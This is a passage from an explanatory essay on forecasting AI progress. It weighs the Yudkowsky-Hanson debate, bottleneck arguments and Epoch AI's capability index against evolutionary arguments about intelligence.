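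Growth can accelerate even while ideas get harder to find, as long as research capacity grows faster than the difficulty. Chips may be an unusually favourable case, since the figures for drugs are much worse. In practice, growth would also slow at physical limits, and Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. He also gives an example of a trend that did not continue. World population grew so fast in the twentieth century that a model published in 1960 projected that it would reach infinity in 2026, but it is now a little over 8 billion.

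Bottlenecks may slow progress before any physical limit does. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit but the other tenth cannot be sped up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Yudkowsky used much the same reasoning in his debate with Hanson. In the 1960s the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart led a team that invented the mouse and built tools to help it build better tools. Hanson asked why this team had not raced ahead of everyone else if self-improvement was so powerful. Yudkowsky replied that the tools had improved only a small part of the work. They made it easier to move text around, but they could not improve the thinking that produced it. A 50 per cent improvement to something that accounts for 5 per cent of a team's performance raises the total by 2.5 per cent, while the same improvement to something that accounts for half raises it by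 25 per cent.

Yudkowsky's and Thorstad's arguments therefore both depend on how much of AI research AI can do. Yudkowsky thinks AI will eventually do nearly all of it, whereas Thorstad expects some slow part to remain.

### What the measurements of AI show

Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen steadily since September 2024, by 14 points a year. For models that do not reason at length before answering, the rate was 6 points a year. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set the June 2026 record. Its score, like those of most recent leading models, is uncertain by about 3 points either way, so one new record is weak evidence about whether the rate has changed.

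Whether this counts as steady or accelerating progress depends partly on the units. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also uses a measure from the evaluation group METR, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. That length has grown roughly exponentially, so Epoch AI takes its logarithm to get an approximately straight line.

The index does not show whether progress has become self-reinforcing. If AI were making its own development much faster, one might expect the line to curve upwards, but it has stayed roughly straight since September 2024. AI's help may still be substantial, because it could be offsetting the growing difficulty of the problems. Any work that AI does not speed up would also limit its effect. If writing code takes 30 per cent of the time on a project and AI makes it instantaneous, the project finishes only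 about 1.4 times as fast. Researchers would have to measure how much faster a laboratory works with AI than without it to tell these explanations apart.

In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that programmers would push an AI smoothly up to human level and somewhat beyond without setting off an intelligence explosion. So far, progress has looked more like that smooth climb than he expected. He was right, however, that an AI able to do something like biology research would also be able to learn many other jobs. Hanson predicted in 2011 that the abilities of advanced AI would come mainly from computing power and a vast store of knowledge, with new designs adding little. Computing power and data have mattered a great deal, but the change in Epoch AI's trend suggests that new training methods mattered too.

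A forecaster who ignored such theories and extended the index at its old rate would also have made a large mistake, predicting 145 for June 2026 when the record was 162. Errors of that size are a reason to use wide ranges in forecasts, but not to prefer evolutionary arguments, since none of them gives a figure for 2026 that could be checked against the result.

For forecasts of the next year or two, evolution adds almost nothing to these measurements, because the index can show changes over periods too short for the fossil record. Over five or ten years, the measured trends become less reliable, because AI may be doing much more of the research that produces them. Even then, the best evidence is about how much of that research AI can do and how quickly the remaining problems get harder. Evolution can suggest possibilities to investigate, such as a jump in capability when systems begin to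 keep what they learn.

The index is of little use for forecasts several decades ahead. It rose by less than 40 points from GPT-4 to the June 2026 record. Thirty more years at the present rate would add 420, and nobody knows what a score that high would mean. Evidence about why brains stopped growing is more relevant to such long-range forecasts, although it concerns how far intelligence could go and not when it would get there.
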